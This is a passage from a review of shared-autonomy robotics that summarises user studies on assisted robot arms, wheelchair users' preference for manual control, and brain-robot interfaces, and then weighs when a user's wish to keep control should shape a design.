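*Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) notes that more aggressive assistance may raise success while reducing the user's agency, and recommends measuring both.

In *Affective Shared Autonomy*, Liang, Tian and colleagues (2026) had 30 people operate a pair of robot arms. Ten had no help, ten had help triggered by fixed rules, and ten had help triggered when software judged that they were frustrated, stressed, tired or sad. The last group gave the highest average rating for overall control, 7.4 out of 10, compared with 6.5 for fixed help and 5.8 for none, but they were slightly less satisfied than the people with fixed help. Help didn't always reduce mental workload, which in the first task averaged 4.3 without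 help and about 6 with either kind.

With ten people in each group, these differences could easily be due to chance. The software also correctly identified people's states only 26% of the time, so the higher control ratings may have little to do with reading emotions.

An evaluation needs to measure both how much control people feel they have and how much influence they actually have, because the two can differ. In Dragan and Srinivasa's study, for example, some people didn't notice that the robot had taken over. Ratings of control measure the feeling, while swapping or scrambling the input measures the influence.

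### When better performance doesn't win people over

Kane Styler, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of a Vision-Guided Shared-Control Robotic Arm System with Power Wheelchair Users*, tested a robot arm with 12 people who had never used one. The participants got a drink and made popcorn, with and without assistance. In the assisted mode, they used a joystick to move the arm roughly into place until a touchscreen showed a circle over an object. When they tapped the circle, the arm did the precise part by itself.

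People finished faster and succeeded more often with assistance. They opened a cabinet, the hardest step in the drinking task, in over 90% of attempts with assistance but only 39% with the joystick alone. Median workload fell from 40.4 to 22.5 for the drinking task and from 50.4 to 24.6 for the popcorn task. Yet only six people preferred the assisted mode, while five preferred the joystick and one liked both.

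People who chose the joystick said it gave them more control and flexibility, and some found it more reliable because the automatic system sometimes couldn't find a path. Several wanted to "beat" the system by doing the task faster themselves. The others liked having less to think about, especially when they were tired.

Median usability ratings were 5 points higher with assistance for the drink task and 7.5 points higher for the popcorn task, but ratings didn't differ significantly between the two modes. The researchers had chosen the number of participants to detect a 20% difference in time, so the study may have missed a small difference in ratings. Everyone also used the assisted mode first, so they had practised the task before using the joystick alone. That may have made the joystick more appealing, but it can't explain why the assisted mode was rated higher.

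The evaluation was originally planned as a single six-hour session, but the first five participants became so fatigued that the researchers split it into two visits of up to three hours, shortened the tasks and left out those five people's data.

An earlier study by the same group found a stronger preference for manual control. Kane Styler, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Control Authority Preferences in Robotic Arm Assistance for Power Wheelchair Users*, worked with ten people at a sports event for veterans. Participants found the joystick more mentally demanding but still preferred it, citing freedom and a sense of accomplishment. In a final round, they could ask for help at any time from a researcher playing the part of the software. Seven did, some because the arm blocked their view or they were tired.

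*Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* (Douglas, Di Vincenzo and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite tendency in people without impairments. In the experiment, 30 healthy adults worked in 15 pairs to serve themselves food and drink with simulated robots, and each pair did the task once at each of three levels of autonomy. At the lowest level, they drove the robots with their eyes, selected objects by looking at them, and chose actions with EEG. At the middle level, they only had to look at a destination and the robot drove there. At the highest level, they used EEG to choose a meal and a drink, and the robot did everything else.

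| Level of autonomy | Pairs that succeeded | Average time spent giving commands |
|---|---|---|
| Assisted teleoperation | 2 of 15 | 249.5 seconds |
| Shared autonomy | 12 of 15 | 142.9 seconds |
| Full automation | 10 of 15 | 17.1 seconds |

Most people preferred full automation, which also had significantly lower workload and higher usability ratings than the other two levels. Success didn't differ significantly between shared autonomy and full automation. Scores for feeling in control varied with the level of autonomy, but no two levels differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. They were somewhat higher with shared autonomy than with full automation (p = 0.065), which is weak evidence that full automation reduces people's sense of agency.

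Even "full automation" in this study involves the user, who still chooses the meal. A robot that chose one of two foods and one of two drinks at random would serve a given person correctly one time in four. Most participants preferred to state a goal and let the robot carry it out.

The brain signal may have added little to that choice. In separate tests, the EEG decoder was right 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing between two options. Users could also clench their jaw to switch to the other option, and the clench detector was right 96% of the time. If noise replaced the EEG, someone who noticed every wrong choice and clenched would still get the right item about 96% of the time.

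### Whether wanting control is reason enough

Suppose a robot arm pours a drink successfully 95% of the time when it acts alone, and 80% of the time when its owner steers with its help. The owner can name the drink in advance, so the robot doesn't need their steering to learn which one they want. If they want to steer anyway, should a designer let them?

The assistance game leaves room for this wish, because its reward can depend on the user's own actions as well as on the result. If a poured drink is worth 1 to the owner and doing the pouring is worth $v$, then steering is better for them whenever

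$$0.80 + v > 0.95$$

or $v$ is more than 0.15. For an owner who values the activity that much, the autonomous arm is only better at part of what they want. The preference for the joystick among wheelchair users is then a reason to keep them involved, and not an error for the designer to correct.

Nobody can measure $v$ directly, so a designer could excuse any clumsy assistant by saying that people enjoy the work. Preferences from a short study are also a poor guide to $v$. Most participants had never used a robot arm before, and some were reacting to automation that had just failed. With longer use, the joystick may lose its appeal, or people may come to trust the automatic mode.

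A fairer test is to offer people a good autonomous mode and a good shared one, give them time to learn both, and see which they keep choosing. They should also be able to switch from day to day, since several wheelchair users wanted more help when they were tired. In the 2025 wheelchair study, a designer who used average ratings to pick one mode for everybody would have disappointed about half the participants with either mode.

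A user's wish for control matters less when other people bear the consequences. A spilled drink mostly affects the person who chose to pour it, but a wheelchair that hits someone in a corridor injures a person who had no say in who was steering.
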